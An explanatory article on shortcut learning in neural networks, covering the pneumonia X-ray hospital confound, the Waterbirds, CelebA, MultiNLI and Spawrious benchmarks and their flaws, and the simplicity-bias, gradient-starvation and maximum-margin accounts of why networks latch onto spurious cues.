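# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations: why mitigating one shortcut can amplify others

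## What are shortcuts and spurious correlations?

A classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people to assign labels to new inputs, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to chest X-rays. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier comes to depend on a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but not in some other setting. Researchers have built many methods to remove shortcuts, but some of their experiments suggest that removing one can make a model more vulnerable to another.

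One well-documented case involves hospital X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image-recognition network on pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the roughly one-fifth of patients held out for testing, the network scored an AUC of 0.931. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

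Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. More than nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks each image by its hospital's pneumonia rate gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. When the researchers tested the network within one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The Indiana figure therefore looks more like the loss of a cue that had inflated the pooled score than a collapse in the network's ability to read lungs.

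Zech and colleagues checked this by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is hard to explain unless the network was using which hospital an image came from.

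Ordinary testing did not reveal this because the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the training patients. The link between hospital and disease was just as strong in the test set, so relying on that link raised the test score too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named this kind of failure "shortcut learning". Older names include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioners' faces. The paper sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training examples, which is ordinary overfitting. Others also work on new examples from the same distribution, including both shortcuts and the rule the designer intended. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish shortcuts from the intended rule.

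In one toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could classify the images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have learned this shortcut because of its design, so which shortcut a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data.

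### The basic terms on one small example

Take 1,000 photographs of birds, half waterbirds and half landbirds, in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time. (The Waterbirds benchmark has the same two-by-two layout.)

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 | 25 |
| Landbird | 25 | 475 |

The label is the type of bird. The bird is the **core feature**, the part of the input that defines the label. The background is a **spurious feature** because it correlates with the label in these photographs but does not define it. A sparrow on a pier is still a landbird. A model that predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water uses a **shortcut**, a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when a correlation in the data changes.

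Each cell of the table is a **group**, the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write a group as the pair g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the spurious attribute. The two cells of 25 are the **conflicting groups** for the background shortcut, because their background suggests the wrong bird. A **group shift** is a change in how common the groups are between training and use. It can happen even if the birds and backgrounds stay the same, for example when the model's next user photographs landbirds at a harbour.

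A rule that looks only at the background gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right. That is 95% average accuracy, with 0% on the 50 photographs where bird and background disagree. Trained networks usually combine cues, so it helps to set this rule beside two others, with figures invented for illustration:

| Rule | Accuracy where cue and label agree | Accuracy where they conflict | Average in training (95% agree) | Average after a shift (50% agree) |
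|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Mostly background, some bird | 99% | 40% | 96% | 69.5% |
| Bird only | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The bird rule, which is the one the designer wanted, has the lowest accuracy on the training mix. **Worst-group accuracy**, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, reverses the order, with 93% for the bird rule, 40% for the mixture and 0% for the background rule (assuming that each rule does equally well on the two conflicting groups). The **shortcut gap** is accuracy on the conflicting groups minus accuracy on the training distribution, which gives 40 − 96 = −56 points for the mixture and zero for the bird rule.

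Standard training goes by the average. **Empirical risk minimisation (ERM)** adjusts a model to make its average loss over the training examples as small as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the correct label. If group g makes up a share p_g of the data and has average loss L_g, the average loss and the worst-group loss are

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g, \qquad L_{\text{wg}} = \max_g L_g .$$

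In the bird data, each large group has a weight of 0.475 and each small one a weight of 0.025. An improvement on landbirds over water therefore counts one nineteenth as much as the same improvement on landbirds over land. Compared with the bird rule, the mixture gains 6 points of accuracy on 95% of the photographs and loses 53 points on the other 5%, for a net gain of about 3 points. ERM uses loss rather than accuracy, but the weights are the same.

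These measures need at least a few conflicting examples. If every waterbird had been photographed over water and every landbird over land, two of the four combinations of bird and background would be missing, and no score computed from the data could distinguish a rule based on the bird from one based on the background. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes the definition in Ye and colleagues because it requires the same cue to occur with more than one label, which excludes perfect correlations even though they can be spurious too. The survey instead defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and says a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

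An **overparameterised** network has more adjustable numbers (parameters) than it needs to fit its training examples, often enough to fit every one exactly. On the bird data, such a network could use the background for 950 photographs and memorise the other 50 individually. Its training accuracy would be perfect, but the memorising wouldn't help it classify a new landbird over water. The Darmstadt survey gives this kind of memorising as a reason overparameterised models are more prone to shortcuts. **Regularisation** is any restraint on training that discourages such a close fit, for example a penalty on large parameter values (weight decay) or stopping the training early.

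*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, recommends regularisation as one defence against spurious correlations. In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues used both weight decay and early stopping on a network of about 7 million parameters, but the network still used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut. Early stopping was unlikely to prevent this because the images used to decide when to stop came from the same hospitals as the training images, so the shortcut improved performance on them too.

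### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, because the two things coincide by chance or a third thing causes both. Machine-learning researchers more often mean that the correlation will not hold where the model will be used. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that 126 (44%) judged correlations by whether they generalise to unseen data. Only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. Relevance to the task came up in 36%, and a paper could count in more than one category.

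The two meanings usually apply to the same cues, but not always. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, but changing the tide would not change the brightness, so the correlation between them is spurious in the causal sense. Because the correlation is also very stable, a model that predicted tides from peak night-time brightness might do reasonably well indefinitely.

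Chest tubes are a harder case. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays of patients with the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, which is harder to see. Most hospitals treat the condition this way, so the network could pass a test at a new hospital and then fail in an emergency department, where patients have not been treated yet. Whether the tube is spurious in the deployment sense therefore depends on the deployment. Bell and Wang fairly complain that authors rarely specify which deployment they mean. They add that if a model had to generalise to every possible distribution, every correlation would be spurious.

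The Darmstadt survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures because of where those pictures came from. Either correlation can lead a model to learn a shortcut, but whether it is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the core feature.

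For the deployment sense there is a short proof that reliance on a spurious feature costs accuracy. It appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on models that choose an algorithm for a problem from the problem's measured features. Let h be the model's prediction, y the true value, and h̄ the prediction averaged over the spurious feature while the core feature stays fixed. Then, with all averages taken over the data the model meets in use,

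$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2].$$

The last term measures how much the prediction changes when only the spurious feature changes. It cannot be negative, so any reliance on that feature adds error. The proof assumes that, when the model is in use, the spurious feature provides no information about y beyond what the core feature already provides. This is a strong condition, and real cues seldom meet it fully. In the paper's own setting, the features that changed between training and use also carried some information that stayed valid, and the argument covers only the information that did not. Removing a cue entirely can therefore discard useful information.

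Some recent definitions combine the two meanings. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, defines shortcuts as signals that are both non-causal and unstable when the distribution shifts. Under this definition, the moonlight model would not count as using a shortcut. Instability is the part that matters for a method meant to protect a model against group shift, because if a cue's link to the label never breaks, there are no groups where the cue conflicts with the label and misleads the model.

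### More than one cue

Real datasets tend to have many spurious features, rather than one as in the bird example. In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia model, to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, a finding that accounts of the study often misattribute to the pneumonia model. The network did not need the token. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the token would therefore have left the shortcut in place. There was a further cue within Mount Sinai, where a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without error, and pneumonia rates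 were 41.1% for inpatient X-rays and 32.8% for emergency ones.

Newer models still learn shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital markers, signs of age and sex, and medical devices among the known cues in chest X-rays, and adds other diseases to the list. The researchers used an image generator to insert a single finding into X-rays of healthy chests, then ran current diagnostic models on the results. In every model they tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. Even in the least affected model, an inserted lung mass raised the scores for the tested findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of that response may be correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when prompted for a different finding. Training on a mixture of real images and edited ones, each with only one added finding, reduced the effect, but the retrained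 model then tended to underpredict a disease when another was present.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a news release about a study of knee X-rays, describes something closer to substitution. The researchers showed that networks could "predict" from a knee X-ray whether the patient abstained from beer or refried beans, apparently from cues such as the clinical site and the X-ray equipment. Attempts to remove these cues had little success. According to Brandon Hill, a co-author of the study, if you stop the model from learning one such element, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored". The news release gives no measurement to support this remark, and testing it properly takes data in which the experimenter knows every cue and can suppress them one at a time. Still, the remark raises the question of what happens to the other shortcuts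 in a dataset when training suppresses one of them.

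## What happens on Waterbirds when the background changes?

Zech and colleagues could not control the link between hospital and pneumonia in their data. To study shortcuts in a controlled way, researchers need data in which they set the correlation themselves. Waterbirds is the dataset they use most for this, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023).

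In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by combining bird photographs from CUB with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. CUB covers 200 species and includes a pixel-level outline of each bird. The researchers counted seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

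There are 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. The 95/5 rule then fixes the other three groups to within about ten images:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | about 1,060 (22%) | 56 (1.2%) |
| Landbird | about 180 (3.8%) | about 3,500 (73%) |

Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a network can also improve its accuracy by predicting "landbird" when the image is ambiguous, which is a second shortcut.

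The test set has a different mix. Half the birds of each type are on water and half are on land, which leaves enough images in every group to measure its accuracy. A plain average over this test set would not describe performance on the training distribution, so Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy A of each group separately and weight it by the group's share of the training data:

$$A_{\text{avg}} \approx 0.73\,A_{\text{landbird, land}} + 0.22\,A_{\text{waterbird, water}} + 0.04\,A_{\text{landbird, water}} + 0.01\,A_{\text{waterbird, land}}$$

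By this formula, a model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only about 1.2 points.

### Perfect in training, 60% in testing

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it for 300 passes through the Waterbirds data. With ERM and the usual settings, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

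The worst group must be one of the two rare ones. An error rate of 40% on waterbirds over water would by itself have lowered average accuracy by almost nine points, but the network's average accuracy was only 2.7 points below 100%.

This does not show up in the training scores, because the network fits all four groups equally well. The groups differ in generalisation, which is how well accuracy on the training images carries over to new ones. Accuracy falls between training and testing by 2.7 points on average and by 40 points in the worst group. This is what we would expect if the network had memorised many of the rare images.

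If memorising is the problem, stronger regularisation might seem to be the cure, but with ERM it made the worst group worse. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight-decay penalty to 10,000 times its usual value, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, worst-group test accuracy was 6.7%. A network that cannot fit everything has to give something up, and the average loss makes the rare groups the cheapest thing to give up. (Group DRO does benefit from the same restraints, because it minimises the loss of the worst group.)

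The early-stopping result also suggests that the fully trained network does more than memorise. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 6.7% after one pass to 60.0% after 300, so the network must have learned something about birds from fitting the rare images that also applies to new images.

### The same failure in faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two datasets whose correlations they had not created. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Blond men are the rarest group.

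In MultiNLI, a model is given two sentences and has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and they often used a negation word when they wanted a contradiction. A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Dividing each of the three labels into examples with and without a negation word gives six groups, and the rarest is entailment with a negation word. The researchers used BERT, a pretrained language model, for this task.

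| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Smallest group | 56 (1.2%) | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,521 (0.7%) |
| Worst-group accuracy in training | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Average test accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Worst-group test accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group test accuracy, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |

The size of the rarest group does not predict how far worst-group accuracy falls below average accuracy. CelebA has about 25 times as many images in its smallest group as Waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy is 19 points lower. MultiNLI has the smallest share of rare examples and the smallest drop. How much a model relies on a cue must also depend on how easy the cue is to learn compared with the real task. The MultiNLI drop is also harder to interpret, because the model gets more than one in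 six sentence pairs wrong on average, and some groups may contain harder sentences.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the spurious feature?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried to measure this. They trained each network twice, once with ERM and once with a loss that gives rare groups more weight, and compared how well the two explain the labels of the worst test group:

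$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the shortcut accounts for much of the difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.15 for MultiNLI.

Bell and colleagues altered the Waterbirds images to check that K tracks the background. K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey, and it rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the background relatively more useful. This is good evidence that Waterbirds measures what its makers intended.

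They then asked whether benchmarks with similar values of K rank mitigation methods similarly, as valid tests of the same thing should. Waterbirds and CelebA passed this test, but MultiNLI failed. The MultiNLI result is less certain, because Bell and colleagues warn that K values from text and image models are not comparable, and most of the benchmarks they compared it with use images. Still, ERM did slightly better than reweighting on MultiNLI's worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments (66.4% against 64.8%), so MultiNLI does behave differently from the two image datasets.

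Bell and colleagues object to CelebA for a different reason. They argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark, because pairing hair colour with a binary gender label reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

### Spawrious, a harder test

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* because they thought Waterbirds and CelebA had become too easy. Group DRO already scored about 90% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and with only two classes a model can often be right by luck. *Spawrious* has four dog breeds and six backgrounds. They generated about 152,000 images with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, and used a captioning model to discard the ones without a visible dog. This filter may not catch dogs of the wrong breed.

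Spawrious has two kinds of correlation, each at three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one version, each dog breed appears against its own background in 97% of its images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images use a background that all four breeds share. The backgrounds change in the test set. In the hard version, for example, bulldogs appear mostly in jungle during training and dachshunds mostly in mountains, but every test bulldog is in the mountains.

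The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In its hard form, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. A network can use the background to identify the pair, and needs the dog's appearance only to choose between the two breeds in it. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test set, so a network that identifies the pair by background is wrong every time, even if it can distinguish bulldogs from dachshunds perfectly.

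With ERM, a ResNet-50 had these accuracies on the test sets, where guessing would give 25%:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

All six methods that Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98–99% on new images with the training backgrounds, but none reached 70% on the medium or hard many-to-many test.

The difficulty labels in Spawrious are only a rough guide. Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations by random search and graded them by how badly an ERM classifier did, and they offer no theory of why one is harder than another. The order can also change with the network. The medium many-to-many test was harder than the hard one for a ResNet-50, but a smaller ResNet-18 scored 51.4% on the medium test and 47.0% on the hard one, as intended. Like Waterbirds, Spawrious is limited to one spurious feature, the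 background.

### How far to trust a Waterbirds score

The rarest training group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so what a network learns about it depends heavily on which images those are. The test set is larger but still adds noise. In a second round of experiments with more tuning, Sagawa and colleagues report 63.7% worst-group accuracy for ERM with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which implies about 640 test images in that group. For a method that scores around 87%, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points, not counting variation from retraining the network.

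The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, is also more balanced than the training set. Sagawa and colleagues chose this to compare methods under stable conditions, and they note that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set split off from a skewed dataset. Scores on Waterbirds are therefore probably somewhat better than the same methods would get in practice.

Some of the labels are also wrong. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds, which they attributed to similar species names. A table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which appears to follow the Waterbirds labels, suggests how this happened. It marks the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as water species, though all three live on land. Each name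 contains the letters "tern", so a text search for terns would match them. The green-tailed towhee, whose name does not contain those letters, is correctly marked as a landbird.

Most of the 200 species are landbirds, so these three make up a larger share of the waterbird images than of the whole dataset. At about 24 training images per species, they would account for around 6% of the images with a waterbird label.

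Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that some of the Places backgrounds already had birds in them, so an image labeled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. They removed those images, corrected the species labels and trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the corrected dataset. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, which they compare with the 60% Sagawa and colleagues reported.

The corrections may not explain all 21 points, because the comparison is between a new training run and an older published figure. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report no run of their own on the uncorrected images, and ERM scores on Waterbirds vary a lot with the training settings, as the fall to 6.7% under early stopping shows. Even so, group DRO's lead over ERM was only 8.5 points on the corrected data, compared with almost 28 in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, so bad data may account for part of what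 the original benchmark appears to measure.

### Does it still separate methods?

Waterbirds still separates ERM from methods designed to resist shortcuts, but it is much less useful for ranking those methods. In experiments by Bell and colleagues, four of the better methods had worst-group accuracies between 84.8% and 87.0%, a spread that sampling noise could produce. Bell and colleagues also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and the same K. On Citybirds, the same four methods scored between 88.2% and 90.5%, but in a different order, and the leader on Waterbirds came third.

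The ranking carries over even less well to other kinds of data. In published results that Bell and colleagues reanalysed, a form of last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. However, NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so spurious correlation is probably not its main difficulty, and a method can do badly on it for other reasons.

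Researchers now also use Waterbirds to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images and are trained on very large collections of images and text. *SpurLens* (2025) tested whether several of these models could tell if an image contained a waterbird, and all of them did noticeably worse when the background was misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. Prompting these models to focus on the target object's features made them more robust on Waterbirds. Both studies used models much smaller than today's largest, but their results show that broad training does not by itself remove the effect of the background.

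These scores are not directly comparable to Sagawa and colleagues' 60%. The vision-language models never trained on the 95/5 mixture, so any reliance on the background comes from correlations in their original training data. The wrong labels also affect them differently. A classifier trained on Waterbirds can learn that meadowlarks are labeled as waterbirds, whereas a vision-language model that correctly calls one a landbird is marked wrong.

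*SpurLens* warns that a model may go wrong because a picture looks artificial rather than because the background misleads it. When Bae and colleagues pasted objects into photographs for their own dataset, some models' responses included the comment that "the image might be a composite or edited photo". In Waterbirds, the birds are pasted onto both matching and mismatched backgrounds, so pasting alone cannot explain a difference between the groups. But a gull in a bamboo forest may look more fake than a gull over the sea, and a Waterbirds score cannot separate that effect from reliance on the background.

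The wording of the prompt also matters. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model family that Bae and colleagues also used, on Waterbirds and Spawrious. Its prompt includes the instruction "Ignore the background for your answer." This tests whether a model can ignore a cue that the prompt names, which is easier than detecting that the cue is misleading.

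Waterbirds tests only for reliance on the background, which is its most serious limit for studying whether removing one shortcut strengthens another. The test set deliberately breaks only the correlation between bird and background, so any other accidental cue in the CUB photographs can work as well there as in training. Suppose photographers caught waterbirds in flight more often than landbirds. A network that switched from using the background to using spread wings would get a higher worst-group accuracy, which would look like a success. Detecting this switch requires a dataset with at least two known cues in each image, such as the later benchmark UrbanCars.

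## Why do neural networks learn shortcuts?

The average loss partly explains why a network uses the background in Waterbirds, but not why it would give the background any weight when the bird alone is enough to classify every image correctly. Researchers have proposed several explanations, all of which start from gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. At each step, gradient descent calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would change the loss. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

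### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that gradient descent favours features that need only a simple decision boundary, the surface separating inputs a network puts in one class from those it puts in the other. In their example, a network has to tell white swans from bears. Colour is the simple feature and fails only on polar bears, while shape is more complex and almost always works.

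One way to measure a feature's simplicity is to count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, a single cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the axis, separating them takes four cuts.

They then built datasets with 50 features, one of the single-cut kind and 49 of the five-band kind. Each feature predicts the label perfectly by itself. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature left the network guessing at random. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once made essentially no difference, so the network was not using them.

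The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph below, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. The trained networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

In another version, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that a single cut could get only 95% of the examples right, while the complex features still allowed 100%. Networks again relied on the simple feature alone. This lowered accuracy even on new examples from the training distribution, which shortcuts usually don't do. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed the problem.

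These results come from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this line of work uses partly synthetic datasets because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. In the digit-and-vehicle images, the two cues also always indicate the same label, so a network can ignore the vehicle and still classify every training image correctly. Waterbirds includes a few training images in which the bird and the background indicate different labels, so a network that relies only on the background misclassifies them.

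### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, describe a mechanism that could leave features unlearned in this way. It comes from the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, let m be the network's score for the correct label, which is negative if the network favours the wrong one. The loss on one example, and the strength with which that example pulls on the parameters, are

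$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

With the logistic loss, an example affects training less as the network's score for the correct label rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score has a magnitude of 0.5 at a score of 0, about 0.047 at 3, and under 0.007 at 5. If the network has already learned to classify waterbirds over water by the water, those images have high scores, so it learns almost nothing more from them, even though they also show the shape of the bird. Learning one cue fastest therefore reduces the gradient available for learning the others.

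In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them with a small gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

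They also proved a version of this. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1, meaning how strongly it figures in the network's response to the training data, and let z₂* be how much the fully trained network responds to feature 2. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the two are linked in training, then

$$\frac{d z_2^{*}}{d s_1^{2}} < 0 ,$$

so strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. The proof covers two classes, two features and extremely wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their parameters.

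To reduce gradient starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on large scores. In the crescent experiment, this reduced the network's response to the horizontal feature and increased its response to the vertical one. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starving the weak features may prevent overfitting if the strong feature remains reliable in use.

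*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied what happens when some training examples contradict the cue. Its inputs were strings of bits, each +1 or −1. In a typical experiment, the label was the product of ten of the bits, and the cue was the product of four others, which is easier to learn because it involves fewer bits. The cue agreed with the label in a fraction λ of the examples.

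The network learns the cue first. Using the cue as well as possible means giving probability λ to the label it suggests. On the agreeing examples (a share λ), the remaining error is then 1 − λ, and on the conflicting ones (a share 1 − λ) it is λ. The total pull towards the core feature is λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ. Without any correlation, the network would start from a probability of one half and the pull would be ½. The ratio of the two is

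$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda) .$$

| Share of examples where cue and label agree | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the core feature, compared with no correlation | 100% | 75% | 36% | 19% | 4% |

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. Once a network has learned to predict the label from the background, with confidence that matches this correlation, the core feature (the bird itself) gets about a fifth of the gradient it would get without the shortcut. Half of that remaining gradient comes from the images where the bird and background conflict, however few they are.

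Starvation in this setting delays learning of the core feature. With an endless supply of fresh examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned that feature completely, even at 99% agreement. On real datasets, which are finite, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also ended up less robust. Even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning, so a shortcut does not have to be much simpler to interfere.

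Networks don't always learn the cue before the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the products with "staircase" functions, whose easier parts help a network learn the harder ones, the network learned both at the same time. At high correlations, the network also retained the cue after learning the core feature. The theory here is incomplete because the formula assumes that one part of the network has already fully learned the cue and the rest has learned nothing.

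### The maximum-margin solution

A different explanation concerns the solution that training converges to. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so after a network has classified every example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the loss by raising the scores. Shah and colleagues cite proofs that, for linear classifiers, when a flat boundary can separate the data, training converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

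*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) and *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) both trace shortcuts to this preference. A small example with invented numbers shows how the preference can lead to shortcuts.

In a simple example, each bird photograph has two features. The core feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background feature is +2 for water and −2 for land, so it separates the photographs more widely than the bird does. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive. The largest-margin classifier has the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give a sum of at least 1 for every training photograph of a waterbird and at most −1 for every one of a landbird. Its margin is 1 divided by the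 length of the weight vector.

Suppose first that every bird is on its matching background. The weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{core}} + 2\,w_{\text{cue}} \ge 1 .$$

A classifier that uses only the bird, with weights (1, 0), classifies everything correctly with a margin of 1. The smallest weights that satisfy the condition are (0.2, 0.4), with a margin of about 2.24. The maximum-margin classifier therefore puts twice as much weight on the background as on the bird. It gives a new waterbird on land a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and so misclassifies it.

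If we add one waterbird on land to the training set, with features (1, −2), the weights must also satisfy w_core − 2w_cue ≥ 1. This one conflicting photograph changes the best solution to (1, 0), which removes the shortcut by giving the cue zero weight.

That cure works only because the classifier has nothing else to go on. Real photographs contain thousands of incidental details. Suppose the waterbird on land stands beside a fence post, which appears in no other training photograph, and let this third feature be 4 there and 0 elsewhere. The conditions are now

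$$w_{\text{core}} + 2\,w_{\text{cue}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{core}} - 2\,w_{\text{cue}} + 4\,w_{\text{post}} \ge 1 .$$

The solution gives each feature a weight of ⅓, with a margin of about 1.73. The classifier gets every training photograph right, including the conflicting one, which it has in effect memorised by its fence post. A new waterbird on land without a post scores ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓, so the classifier labels it a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern on Waterbirds, with perfect accuracy in training and many errors on new birds from the rare groups.

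Adding more conflicting photographs gradually reduces the weight on the background. With k of them, each with a different oddity of the same size, that weight is 2/(5 + k). The classifier correctly labels birds in new conflicting photographs once k is above 3, but the weight on the background never reaches zero.

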